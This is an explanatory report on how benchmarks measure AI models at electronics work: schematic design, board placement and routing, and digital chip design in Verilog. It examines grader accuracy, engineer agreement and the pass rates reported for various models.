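The best combination scored lower on the seven easiest boards than on the medium or hard ones. It scored 13.75% on medium boards, 7.08% on hard ones and 2.00% on extreme ones. Its average over all 35 boards was 5%, equivalent to full credit on 1.75 boards. The medium, hard and extreme boards account for 1.5 of that, so the other 14 share 0.25. Even if all of it went to the seven easiest, they would average less than 4%. It is strange that an agent would do worse on a simple connector board than on a power-supply board. The agent may have been careless with the easy tasks, or the grader may be too strict about them.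 An engineer could check by inspecting those seven submissions.

All six runs without web access, using GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex CLI, scored zero. None produced a readable project, so the zeros don't prove that the models know no electronics. The developers treat these runs as a calibration of the harness and prompts, not as a measure of what a model can do from memory. With web access, an agent can look for the original design and adapt it, which makes the 4.58% look worse.

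The ICML 2026 version of *EDA Bench* repeats 4.58% as the best score, so that score is still GPT-5.5's, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 on other electronics benchmarks. Future runs with web access will also need some protection, because the developers have published the reference boards and contracts, and an agent that finds them can copy the answer.

### Checking the wiring against the datasheets

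A grader can also look inside the circuit and check for properties that any correct answer would share. For example, a chip's supply and ground pins must never be on the same net. Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) built a grader of this kind for schematics in *PCBSchemaGen*. It needs no reference answer, simulation or language model during grading.

Each task gives the agent a description, the names of the inputs and outputs, and a list of required parts. The agent writes the circuit in Python with SKiDL. The grader turns the code into a graph whose nodes are components and nets, with an edge wherever a component's pin belongs to a net.

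The rules come from datasheets. For each chip, a language model reads the pin table in advance and gives every pin one of 32 roles, such as supply, ground, logic input or transistor gate. It then fills in four rule templates, which require that supply and ground be separate, certain pins be connected, something drive each gate, and the two halves of a differential pair be on different nets. On a sample of 482 pins, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong answers, was 0.91 for roles and 0.86 for rules. After repairs and spot checks by people, the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.98.

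The grader applies five groups of checks and reports the most severe group that contains an error. Each group has a base score, r. If the grader finds E errors in that group, the design scores

V = r + (r′ − r) × (1 − min(E / E_max, 1)),

where r′ is the base score of the next group and E_max is a fixed number of errors at which the design loses all partial credit within the group. A regulator whose enable pin never reaches a supply has one error in the first group. With r = 0.3, r′ = 0.4 and E_max = 10, it scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39. The table gives one example for each group, from the most to the least severe.

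| Check | Example of an error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic electrical rules | A regulator's enable pin never reaches a supply | 0.39 |
| Power rules | A transistor's separate sensing pin shares a net with its main current | 0.475 |
| Pin roles | A driver's high-side and low-side outputs are swapped | 0.598 |
| Connection templates | A current-sensing amplifier lacks its input filter capacitor | 0.65 |
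| Topology | A voltage converter's inductor is on the wrong net | 0.94 |

A design passes only if it scores 1.0. The agent can see from a partial score how close its design is, which is useful because it may repair the design up to three times using messages from the same grader.

The topology check comes closest to comparing a design with a reference. It searches the circuit for one of five small skeletons, such as the two transistors and inductor that form the core of a step-down converter. Only the pins of chips, power transistors and inductors have to match exactly, so the agent can add resistors and capacitors around them. The researchers took these skeletons from chip makers' application notes, not from solutions to the tasks.

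In a July 2026 poster, Zou and colleagues break down the pass rates of two models by circuit type. Both models ran in the PCBSchemaGen harness.

| Type of circuit | Tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog sensing and filters | 11 | 80.0% | 61.8% |
| Power supply | 6 | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| Power stage and gate driver | 9 | 91.8% | 74.1% |
| Power converter | 7 | 73.3% | 57.2% |
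| Digital and microcontroller | 13 | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Data acquisition | 7 | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Battery management and motor control | 4 | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| System integration | 8 | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| All | 65 | 77.5% | 63.6% |

The models did worst on circuits that combine several functions. The figures for battery and motor circuits come from only four tasks, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the drop.

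In the paper's tests from spring 2026, stronger models scored higher. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of attempts on a revised set of 62 tasks and 85.1% on the 17 hard ones. It passed 79.3% on 165 tasks that the researchers derived from open-source schematics after freezing the grader. The paper classifies 77 of those 165 tasks as hard, but the published data, *PCBSchemaGen Benchmarks*, labels only 35 as hard, so comparing results on hard tasks requires knowing which labels were used.

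These rates are about twenty times the best score on *EDA Bench*, but the tasks are much narrower. The prompt lists the required parts, the harness supplies their pin tables, and the agent doesn't have to place components or draw tracks.

### Does an engineer agree with the grader?

To find out how often this grader is wrong, the researchers gave a board designer 150 designs it had passed and 150 it had failed. The designer had more than ten years' experience and had not helped build the benchmark. For each design, the designer saw the prompt, the code and the schematic, but not the grader's verdict or the name of the model.

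| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 140 | 10 |
| Grader rejects | 4 | 146 |

They agreed on 286 designs, or 95.3%. Two judges who toss coins also agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Since the grader accepted exactly half of the sample, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.953 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.91. The poster reports 0.913 for a larger sample of more than 500 designs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

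The engineer judged 6.7% of the accepted designs to be wrong (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 11.8%) and 2.7% of the rejected designs to be right. The researchers subtract 6.7 percentage points from GPT-5.4's 94.0% to get a cautious 87.3%. A more exact correction removes 6.7% of the accepted designs and adds back 2.7% of the rejected ones, which gives 87.9%. Both corrections assume that GPT-5.4 makes the same kinds of mistakes as the other models in the sample.

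Several disagreements concerned circuits that work only under certain conditions, such as a diode arrangement that works at one switching frequency. An overly strict electrical rule check (ERC) caused three of the four wrong rejections.

ERC alone would have been far too lenient. It would have passed 98.3% of designs for easy tasks and 84.9% for the other tasks, while the full grader passed 88.1% and 72.4%, respectively. Zou and colleagues attribute the whole difference to faults that ERC misses. The stricter checks probably rejected a few of those designs by mistake, but the engineer's review suggests that most of the extra rejections were correct.

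High agreement with one engineer is limited evidence, because nobody knows how often two engineers would have agreed on the same 300 designs. The engineer also read the circuits without building them and could easily have missed wrong component values, which the grader isn't designed to find either. For example, one of the prompts includes a circuit that measures a 400-volt line, using three 100-kilohm resistors and one 200-ohm resistor to reduce the voltage to about 0.27 volts for an amplifier. If an agent used 20 kilohms instead of 200 ohms, the amplifier would get 25 volts and probably fail, even though every wire would be in the right place.

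### Rules written for each board

A simulation could catch that wrong resistor. Qiu and colleagues wrote both wiring rules and simulation tests for the tasks in the board-level HWE-Bench. They collected 300 projects in eight fields from GitHub and the hardware-sharing site OSHWLab, along with 2,914 datasheets, which a language model converted into structured lists of pins.

The researchers rewrote each project's description as a clearer set of requirements. Where a description lacked detail, they added it from the finished design. This makes the task gradable, but it can also steer the agent towards the original engineer's solution, so the benchmark may test less design freedom than its prompts appear to allow.

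The model then works through four fixed steps. It divides the circuit into modules, assigns parts to each module, writes a netlist for each one, and joins these into a netlist for the whole board. In one example, a soldering station, a model without enough guidance gave the same transistor label different roles in two modules. The conflict disappeared when the prompt made the model first trace the signal from the microcontroller to the heater.

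For the wiring rules, the grader groups a microcontroller's pins by function, such as those that can serve a particular data bus and those for general use. A rule can then accept any suitable pin, not just the one used on the original board. This handles a common and harmless difference between designs, but it doesn't help when an agent uses a different kind of circuit.

For the simulation, human experts first build a working version of the circuit in SPICE and wrap it in a test script. The grader converts the agent's netlist to SPICE, runs it in LTspice and checks that the voltages and currents at chosen points stay within their limits, failing the circuit if it finds overvoltage or a short circuit.

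Across the six models, the average score was 71.84% on the wiring rules and 58.65% in simulation. Industrial circuits were the easiest, at 83% on the rules and 82% in simulation, perhaps because they use standard interfaces that are common in training data. Designs for connected household devices and similar products scored 75% on the rules but only 45% in simulation. Only 8.15% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs were right as a whole, compared with 6.58% of GPT-5.2's and between 4.4% and 5.2% for each of the other four models. These were one-way runs through the four steps, in March 2026 or earlier.

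In the averages Qiu and colleagues report, all six models did worse in simulation than on the rules. However, they write that most models did better in simulation, and suggest this is because models often find connections that work but violate a rigid rule. That explanation may still hold in some fields, such as aerospace circuits, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 70% of the simulation tests and 64% of the rules. They also concede that no single rule can cover every valid way to design a circuit. An engineer could review the designs that passed in simulation but failed a rule to determine how many of those failures were unfair.

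### Which mistakes get through?

The three graders would treat the same design differently. The table shows the likely outcomes for a few cases, inferred from how each grader works.

| Submitted design | *EDA Bench* | Zou and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wiring, wrong resistor value | Rejects it if the fault changes a measured output | Accepts it | Rejects it if the fault changes a measured voltage or current |
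| Right schematic, broken copper track | Rejects it | Doesn't look at copper | Doesn't look at copper |
| Working circuit with an unexpected chip | Accepts it if the grader recognises the chip's function | Rejects it if a required part is missing | May reject it under rules written for the original chip |
| Right circuit that overheats | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it unless a current exceeds its limit |

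Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Someone about to order a thousand boards should worry about wrong acceptances, because each one may waste a production run. For ranking models, wrong rejections can be just as harmful, because they lower the scores of models that produce original designs and favour models that have memorised the popular open-source solution.

Repeated attempts make wrong acceptances more likely. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of faulty designs, and an agent submits up to four different faulty designs, stopping when one passes. The chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A grader that is good enough for a single check may be too weak for an agent that can keep submitting designs until one passes.

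### When a language model is the judge

Some researchers ask a language model to grade the circuit instead. *CircuitLM* (Al Hasan, Raiyan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 hobby-style projects built around microcontroller boards such as the Arduino. It did not use SPICE because such a circuit's behaviour depends largely on the program running on the microcontroller. It also left out ERC because its system produces a readable drawing and no formal netlist.

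The first reason is good, because a SPICE model of the wiring can't show whether an alarm sounds if software decides when to sound it. The second is weaker, because their file format lists every connection between pins. A program could turn that list into a netlist and check it for shorts.

One scoring method bases 40% of the score on a program that checks whether the parts and pins exist in a library of 50 components. The other 60% comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks for electrical faults and sorts them into four levels of severity, from a shorted supply to a missing capacitor that would only improve reliability. Each fault subtracts points from a starting score of 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score of six models, 8.50 out of 10, with 9.96 for the library check and 7.53 for electrical logic. Most models failed at simple analog filters.

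Like an EEBench score, the 7.53 is not a pass rate, and it also depends on what the judge detects. Al Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge can be inconsistent and suggest using several models.

Three electrical engineers reviewed a quarter of the circuits and rebuilt some in online simulators. The researchers report that the engineers' assessments correlate strongly with the judge's scores. This correlation supports using the scores to rank circuits, but is weaker evidence than the blind review of PCBSchemaGen. A judge that scored every circuit two points too high would still correlate perfectly with the engineers, but would pass circuits they would reject.

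A language model is more useful for judging qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a schematic is readable or whether the parts suit a vaguely worded request. A program can detect a shorted supply with less computation and gives the same answer every time. Anyone using a language model as a judge can test it on the same sabotaged and harmlessly altered boards as any other grader, running it several times on each board to see how much its verdicts vary.

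## How well do models place and route circuit boards?

Once a circuit is designed, laying out its board means placing the components and routing the copper traces that connect them. Language models have recently become good at routing, at least on boards with up to about a hundred solder pads. In November 2026, an agent routed ten real boards of roughly that size or smaller without an error, but it finished only four of ten larger ones. There is much less evidence about placement, which many engineers consider harder.

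### Six decades of automatic routing

Routing is a geometric problem with clear rules. The router draws tracks to join the pads (metal contacts) in each net, which is a group of pads that share a signal. Tracks of different nets must not come too close together. Where two tracks would cross, one can go through a via (a plated hole) to another layer of the board.

Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWorld*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

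minimise λ_w ℓ + λ_v n_via, subject to n_drv = 0.

Here ℓ is the total length of the tracks, n_via is the number of vias, and n_drv is the number of design rule violations. The user chooses the weights λ_w and λ_v. A program can calculate all three quantities in seconds, so routing is far easier to automate than most of an engineer's work.

C. Y. Lee of Bell Labs published a routing algorithm in 1961, and companies were selling routers based on it in the 1970s, according to Quilter. The algorithm divides the board into small squares. It writes 0 on the starting pad, 1 on the free squares next to it, 2 on the free squares next to those, and so on until the numbers reach the target. Following the numbers back down to 0 gives a shortest path. The algorithm always finds a path if one exists, but it routes only one connection at a time, and every finished track is an obstacle for the next. Later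 routers therefore rip up tracks that are in the way and route them again.

Engineers still distrust these tools because a board can have every connection and pass DRC but work badly. For example, the current in a fast signal returns through the ground copper beneath its track. If the track crosses a gap in that copper, the return current has to detour and the board may emit radio interference, even though the router has met its objective.

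### Why placement is often harder

A traditional router takes the components' positions as given. In a KiCad forum debate prompted by OpenAI's demonstration of board layout in September 2026, one member called placement "the hard problem" and said that autorouters have handled well-placed boards acceptably for thirty years.

Placement is difficult partly because the netlist leaves out much of the information needed. A chip usually needs a small capacitor within a few millimetres of its supply pin, to provide current when the chip switches. If a board has 20 of these capacitors, the netlist may show all of them between the same supply and ground, with no record of which one belongs to which chip. A program could put them all in one corner, and the router would connect them without breaking a rule.

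There are also a great many possible placements. Fifty components with four possible orientations each can be arranged in about 10³⁰ ways even if their positions are fixed. The only sure way to tell whether a placement can be routed is to route it, so each candidate is slow to check.

### Knowing how to lay out a board

Two models released in 2025 could already answer most textbook questions about layout. In *PCB-Bench*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 answered 92% to 99% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 88% to 99%, depending on the category. Random guessing would give 20%.

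The models did somewhat worse with pictures. GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of the basic multiple-choice questions about board images and filled in 76% of the blanks. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every wiring error, but all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains only 11 questions.

*PCB-Bench* concludes that models have basic knowledge of placement and routing but can't replace people in realistic, open-ended work. That was probably true of the models it tested, but the benchmark is weak evidence for it because no model had to produce a board. The benchmark scored open-ended answers by their similarity to a reference text, and a fluent wrong answer can be quite similar to a right one.

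A differential pair carries one signal as two opposite voltages on two tracks. One of the questions asks how long the tracks should be, and the answer is equally long. An agent that would answer this correctly can still route the pair badly, as later happened on a USB board.

### Routing inside KiCad

Song and colleagues at LG AI Research published PCBWorld in July 2026 to test routing. The agent gets a KiCad board with its components in place but no tracks. It can take six actions: select a net, start at a pad, draw a track to a point, draw a track and add a via, let KiCad complete the connection to the nearest pad on the same layer, and release the net. KiCad's routing engine carries out each action and, depending on the mode, can push other tracks aside or go around them.

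Suppose a track on the top layer has to go from one corner of a board to the other, and a connector blocks the way. The agent draws a short track away from the first pad, adds a via, crosses under the connector on the bottom layer, and returns to the top layer through another via just before the second pad. If it reaches the second pad's position while on the bottom layer, it can't connect to the pad from there, because the rules forbid a via on a pad.

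The test boards come in four groups:

- 128 synthetic boards with 8 to 21 pads
- 100 small real boards with up to 31 pads
- 287 medium real boards with up to 100 pads
- 292 large real boards with up to 2,103 pads

The 679 real boards are open-source designs that still passed KiCad's checks after conversion to its current format. To keep that many of the 1,182 candidates, Song and colleagues relaxed or switched off several manufacturing checks that newer versions of KiCad apply by default. They tested models on 99 of the small boards and ten medium ones, and left the large ones for later research.

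The main score is the clean-pass rate. A board passes only if every connection is complete and KiCad reports no error-level violations. A second score, called potential, measures how good an imperfect board is:

Φ = −(f + λ_w ℓ + λ_v n_via), where f = 3 ln(1 + x/2) + Σ ln(1 + xᵢ/2).

In this formula, x is the number of nets with at least one violation and xᵢ is the number of violations on net i. The first violation on a clean board lowers the reward by 4 ln 1.5, or about 1.62 points, as much as 811 mm of extra track does at the default weight of 0.002 per millimetre. A second violation on the same net lowers it by only 0.29. Song and colleagues chose this formula because a factory can't use a board with even one violation, so most of the reward should come from removing the last one.

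The experiment compared language models with rule-based routers and with a small neural network that learned by trial and error on 10,000 synthetic boards. The table gives clean-pass rates for a single run and, in brackets, for the best of five runs, chosen by potential. KiCadRoutingTools gives the same result every time.

| Router | Synthetic | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting (rule-based) | 100% (100%) | 75% (80%) | 64% (78%) |
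| KiCadRoutingTools (rule-based) | 100% | 74% | 20% |
| Learned router | 98% (100%) | 68% (86%) | 21% (45%) |
| Learned router without auto-complete | 100% (100%) | 81% (94%) | 22% (42%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% (96%) | 42% (65%) | 0% (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% (58%) | 13% (28%) | 0% (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14% (33%) | 19% (34%) | 0% (0%) |

GPT-5.4 was also slow. It took an average of 231 seconds and about 425,000 tokens for each small board, while the learned routers took two or three seconds.

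The same model did far worse with less help from KiCad. On the small boards, GPT-5.4's best-of-five rate was 65% when it saw the board after each action. It fell to 19% when the model had to write all its actions in advance, and to 2% when it wrote the coordinates of the copper into the board file. The average number of violations rose from 1.3 to 16 and then to 35.

Even the 65% probably understates what GPT-5.4 could do, because the harness was restrictive. Song and colleagues describe DRC feedback as a central feature of PCBWorld, but the language models' prompt doesn't list any violations, while the learned router receives up to 32. GPT-5.4 could write at most 256 tokens per turn, saw only its last two turns and had 200 steps per board. It also couldn't delete tracks, which KiCad allows, because the researchers wanted to keep the set of actions small.

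A bad start is hard to undo when a model can't delete tracks. On one adapter board, the successful runs began with one particular net. The failed runs began with another and never recovered, whereas a human engineer would have removed the first track.

### Letting the model plan and a program draw

*PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) uses an ordinary program for most of the routing and a language model when that program gets stuck.

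The program first decides which pads in each net to join directly, using a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. It starts with the shortest nets. For each link, it draws a rectangle around the two pads, with a 1.5 mm margin, and KiCad's routing engine looks for a path inside it. If that fails, the program tries other intermediate points, a detour or a different starting pad.

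When these attempts fail too, the model receives pictures of the board and a report on each failed connection. The report shows where the track stopped, what may be blocking it and, in some cases, where a via would fit. The model replies with changes to the plan, such as a new corridor on the other layer, and the program tries again, keeping the connections that already work. The model can revise the plan up to 12 times per board.

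Zhang and colleagues kept PCBWorld's strict pass criterion and added ten of the large boards. The next table shows clean-pass rates for single runs. The step-by-step agent is PCBWorld's own.

| Router | Synthetic (128) | Small (99) | Medium (10) | Large (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting | 100% | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| Step-by-step agent, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63.3% | 34.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent, no language model | 96.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
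| PCBRouteAgent, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 92.9% | 80% | 10% |
| PCBRouteAgent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 94.9% | 100% | 40% |

Without a language model, PCBRouteAgent passed 53.5% of the small boards, more than Haiku 5.5 did when it chose every action itself. So a good part of PCBRouteAgent's success comes from conventional programming. But the program alone finished none of the 20 medium and large boards, although it made 89% of the connections on the medium ones and 83% on the large ones. With Opus 5.5 revising the plans, it finished 14 of the 20.

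Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the model with a rule-based program for revising plans, so their result doesn't show that the job needs a language model. Freerouting, which uses no language model, passed 64% of the medium boards, so conventional methods can resolve many of the same conflicts.

Ten boards is also a small sample. A router with a true pass rate of 75% would pass all ten medium boards about 6% of the time, and Opus 5.5 leads Freerouting by only one board on the large boards. Opus also had extra help from up to five rounds of automatic repairs to track angles and, on the medium boards, from retries when its response failed. The evidence for improvement on the 99 small boards is much stronger.

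Zhang and colleagues also scored the original engineers' layouts for the ten large boards. Only nine passed, even though Song and colleagues had supposedly kept only boards that pass. The two evaluations must differ somewhere, and one of the ten may be impossible to pass as tested.

Asking the model for plans instead of single moves is also much cheaper. With Haiku 5.5, PCBRouteAgent made 172 model calls for all 247 boards and cost $4.77, while the step-by-step agent made 22,529 calls and cost $20.72.

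### Boards that pass but still need an engineer

On the medium boards, Opus 5.5's layouts averaged 592 mm of track and 4.0 vias, compared with 570 mm and 6.7 vias in the engineers' originals. By these measures the model's layouts are about as good as the engineers', but neither measure reflects what a signal is for.

One of the medium boards has a USB connection, whose two data tracks form a differential pair. In the original layout, they run side by side and are each 30.25 mm long. PCBRouteAgent completed all 55 connections on the board and got a clean pass, but it routed the two tracks separately, at 34.03 and 36.49 mm. The planning input didn't include this pairing.

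The length difference would probably do no harm here. It delays one signal by roughly 16 trillionths of a second, while a bit on this full-speed USB link lasts about 83 billionths. On a 10-gigabit link, the same delay would be about a sixth of a bit. Separate paths can also pick up different interference at any speed. KiCad can check a pair's gap and length difference, but only if the project sets limits for them.

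The failures on large boards look more like ordinary planning mistakes. On one such board, Opus 5.5 completed 70 of 83 connections. The program routed a sensor's power before its clock and data lines, and the power track then blocked both. The repair steps removed the unfinished attempts to route those lines but left the power track in place.

### What did GPT-6 Astra's demonstration show?

Neither PCBWorld nor PCBRouteAgent lets the agent move a component, but OpenAI's demonstration in September did include placement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists laying out a board in KiCad as one of several examples of the model working directly in professional software.

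The public video of the run lasts 15 seconds, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says its clips are edited excerpts. The post's tables include no test of board layout. The closest is BenchCAD, where Astra scored 95.9%, but it tests reconstruction of mechanical parts. The video shows that Astra can use KiCad well enough to place and connect a board at least once, but not how large a board it can handle or whether the board would work when built.

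Some engineers thought people were excited about the wrong thing. A few days after the launch, the KiCad user jessfraz wrote in *home hardware part one* (2026) that the benefit was getting through an electrical engineer's work, including the parts people hate, rather than "one-shotting a PCB".

Quilter went further and argued that language models are badly suited to layout, the task its own product automates. Its arguments can be compared with the results published two months later.

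Quilter's best argument is that a model operating KiCad has the same goal as an old autorouter, complete connections and no rule violations, and that nothing in the process calculates how the circuit will behave. The USB board is a good example. Quilter concedes that a model could call a program to do the calculation, but says the model would then have to turn the results into geometry, which is where Quilter expects models to be weakest. PCBRouteAgent is evidence against this. Opus 5.5 turned reports of failed connections into new corridors and via positions, and the number of medium boards that passed rose from zero to ten. However, those reports were about obstacles rather than electrical behaviour.

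Quilter also says that early routing decisions restrict later ones and that a language model can't learn from these delayed effects. The blocked sensor lines are consistent with the first claim. But the same post quotes one of Quilter's engineers saying about the router that "we can't do some sort of backtracking", so the problem isn't unique to language models.

A third argument is that most professional boards are proprietary, which leaves models little to learn from. This matters less if synthetic boards are a good substitute. Song and colleagues' learned router trained only on synthetic boards and passed up to 81% of the small real boards in a single run. Quilter also trains its system on synthetic problems, and a developer could train a language model on them too.

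Quilter's argument is stronger on placement, because there is little evidence against it. *EDA Bench* requires agents to place components as well as route them, but its low scores from May also reflect faults in the circuits. Quilter's main evidence for its own product is a computer board that it placed, routed and had manufactured. Like OpenAI's video, this shows only one success, but anyone can inspect the board's design files.

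PCBWorld could provide a common test, because its grader accepts any finished KiCad board, whichever tool made it. OpenAI and Quilter could route the large boards and publish their clean-pass rates. To test placement as well, someone would have to take the components off the boards first and turn on KiCad's check for overlapping parts, which Song and colleagues' settings turn off.

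## How well do models design digital chips?

Models now write short pieces of chip code almost without error, but most of their attempts at a whole chip fail. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports that the startup ChipAgents' AI tool for chip design solved 97.4% of a well-known set of small exercises. In October 2026, ChipAgents and Nvidia released a much harder benchmark that covers far more of an engineer's work. The best agent scored 16.6% on it, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

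### Exercises of about twenty lines

The 2023 benchmarks VerilogEval and RTLLM test whether a model can write one module of RTL in Verilog, a common language for describing digital circuits. Both start with a written specification and end with simulation. Most VerilogEval problems come from HDLBits, a website where students practise Verilog, according to *VHDLSuite* (2026).

A typical exercise of this kind asks for a counter that goes from 0 to 9, starts again at 0 and has a reset input. The important part of the answer is short:

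```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)           count <= 0;
  else if (count == 9) count <= 0;
  else                 count <= count + 1;
```

The grader compiles and simulates the module. VerilogEval feeds the same inputs to the model's module and to a correct reference module, then compares their outputs. An RTLLM testbench contains its own checks and needs no reference module. If the model writes 10 where the code above has 9, then ten clock cycles after the reset its counter shows 10, while the reference returns to 0. A testbench that stopped after eight cycles would not detect the mistake.

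These tests soon became too easy for newer models. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o passed 63% of VerilogEval's specification tasks and that agents reached 94%. ChipAgents passed 97.4% (152 of 156), so a better system could solve at most four more tasks, and some of those four may be faulty.

Models have probably also seen some of the answers. Young, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LiveVerilogEval* that training data overlaps with existing Verilog benchmarks, which inflates scores. The risk is especially high for exercises from a public teaching site, because students post their solutions online.

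### A repository with hidden tests

Pinckney and colleagues at NVIDIA built a broader benchmark called CVDP. About 35 engineers, each with more than four years' experience, wrote 1,313 problems, and the researchers kept 783 after quality checks. The problems start from a specification or from existing code, and none goes as far as a chip layout.

In 166 of the problems, an agent works in a small repository inside an isolated container, where it can read files and run a simulator. For example, it may combine several finished modules into a larger one and write the logic that connects them. Afterwards, the grader runs tests that the agent never sees. These are usually Python scripts that drive the simulated circuit and check its outputs. The researchers confirmed that every reference solution passes its tests and that the unfinished starting code fails them.

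However, for the published scores on these 166 problems, each model got the files in one prompt and had to answer without running anything, because no general-purpose open-source agent for hardware existed in June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 29% of the problems and GPT-4.1 passed 21%. On the 26 problems about combining modules, Claude passed 24%.

The other 617 problems were meant for a single prompt from the start, and 494 of them require writing code. The table gives pass rates for those 494, averaged over five attempts.

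| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete partly written RTL | 94 | 34% | 37% |
| Write RTL from a specification | 78 | 48% | 44% |
| Modify existing RTL | 56 | 45% | 37% |
| Improve RTL (style, size or speed) | 41 | 44% | 32% |
| Fix a bug | 36 | 53% | 45% |
| Write a testbench's inputs | 68 | 25% | 16% |
| Write a testbench's checks | 53 | 6% | 10% |
| Write assertions (properties to check) | 68 | 19% | 12% |

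Claude passed about 43% of the tasks that involve writing or repairing a circuit, but only about 18% of those that involve testing one. The models often wrote testbenches that did not compile. This may be because companies publish few professional testbenches for models to learn from. Pinckney and colleagues instead suggest that models struggle because a testbench is a sequence of instructions, while RTL declares a circuit's structure. That seems less likely, since models do best at ordinary software, which is also mostly sequences of instructions. The weakness matters for agents because an agent working alone has to test its own circuit.

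The remaining 123 problems test comprehension, and their scores are less reliable because o4-mini graded the answers to technical questions, including its own. It scored 88% on circuits and 89% on testbenches, and no other model scored higher on either.

### Modules inside modules

Real chips consist of modules that contain other modules. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moves toward this structure with 44 modules. They average 62 lines of code and 439 logic cells after synthesis, compared with 16 lines and 31 cells in the second version of VerilogEval. Nine of ChipBench's modules are parts of open-source processors, such as branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next. Another six contain smaller modules. The prompt includes the code for these smaller modules and the model writes only the outer one, because every model failed when it had to write the complete hierarchy.

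Like VerilogEval, ChipBench gives the model a description of a circuit and tests the result only in simulation. Its grader compares the model's circuit with a reference on hand-picked cases and on more than 1,000 random inputs. The hand-picked cases are meant to cover likely trouble spots, such as the largest possible value, because random inputs alone could easily miss a rare fault. If a circuit fails for only one of the 65,536 values of a 16-bit input, 1,000 random values have a 1.5% chance of including it.

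Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each passed 30.7% on the first attempt, and GPT-5.2 passed 26.3%. GPT-4o passed 10.4%, compared with about 65% on VerilogEval and RTLLM. A DeepSeek model scored 37.4% using MAGE, a harness in which several agents sample, debug and choose between designs. MAGE scores 95% on VerilogEval.

Small differences between these averages mean little. Yu and colleagues give equal weight to three groups, the self-contained modules, the six hierarchical modules and the nine processor parts, so a single hierarchical module is worth 5.6 percentage points, more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 1.1% is also hard to believe, since the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.2%. Perhaps the compiler rejected the format of Gemini's answers.

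With ten attempts, Opus 4.5's average rose to 40.7%, but it still solved only two of the nine processor parts. Either it couldn't design the other seven, or the prompts left out something that the tests require. An engineer could find out which by reading the failed designs.

ChipBench also tests whether language models can write reference models, which are programs, in Python for example, that predict what a circuit should output. Verification engineers check the RTL against them. Opus 4.5 wrote 40% of the Python reference models correctly for self-contained modules and none correctly for the other kinds of module, for an average of 13.3%.

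That is a poor result for a model that writes Python well, but hardware poses a problem that ordinary Python code doesn't. In Verilog, `a <= b` and `b <= a` swap two registers, because both take effect at the same clock tick. In Python, `a = b` followed by `b = a` leaves both variables with the old value of `b`. So a correct reference model has to save every old value before it changes anything.

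### Repairing a design

Models are better at fixing chip code than at writing it, at least when the fault is in one small module. ChipBench's 89 debugging tasks were made by planting errors in correct modules, such as an addition in place of a multiplication, or a value that arrives one clock cycle late. In half of the setups, the model also gets a recording of the circuit's signals, which an engineer would normally look at first. Pass rates were generally 5 to 20 percentage points higher than for writing modules. Bug fixing was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best category in CVDP. Debugging is probably easier because most of the code is already correct.

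A bug in a real project can be much harder to find. The symptom may appear in the memory controller while the fault is in a queue three modules away, and a repair can break something else. The other HWE-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in April 2026, therefore uses repair tasks in whole hardware repositories (Wang, 2026, *Between Spark and Silicon*).

CVDP has moved in the same direction. According to Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*, version 1.1.0, from June 2026, adds 100 larger problems with planted bugs, drawn from more than 40 open-source repositories. It also includes a setup for running Claude Code, so researchers can now test an agent on CVDP without first building a harness.

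Some tests now use far larger circuits. *ChipProgramBench* (2026) requires an agent to build a circuit that behaves the same way as a working one it can examine only through its pins. The 18 reference circuits have between 3,700 and 648,400 cells, so even the smallest is about eight times the size of an average ChipBench module. The grader uses 2,808 hidden tests that average about 13,000 clock cycles, long enough to catch some faults that a short simulation would miss. The task avoids ambiguous specifications because the agent can always test the working circuit, but it doesn't measure whether the agent can decide what to build.

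### Deciding what hardware to build

*HSCO-Bench*, by Tsai, Chiu and colleagues at Columbia University and IBM (2026), lets the agent decide part of what the circuit should do, whereas in all the tests so far someone else has decided this. The test starts with a C program that runs on a simple processor. The agent has to find the slow parts, design accelerators (circuits that do one kind of calculation quickly), and connect them to the processor and memory in a system on a chip. The process stops at a working prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

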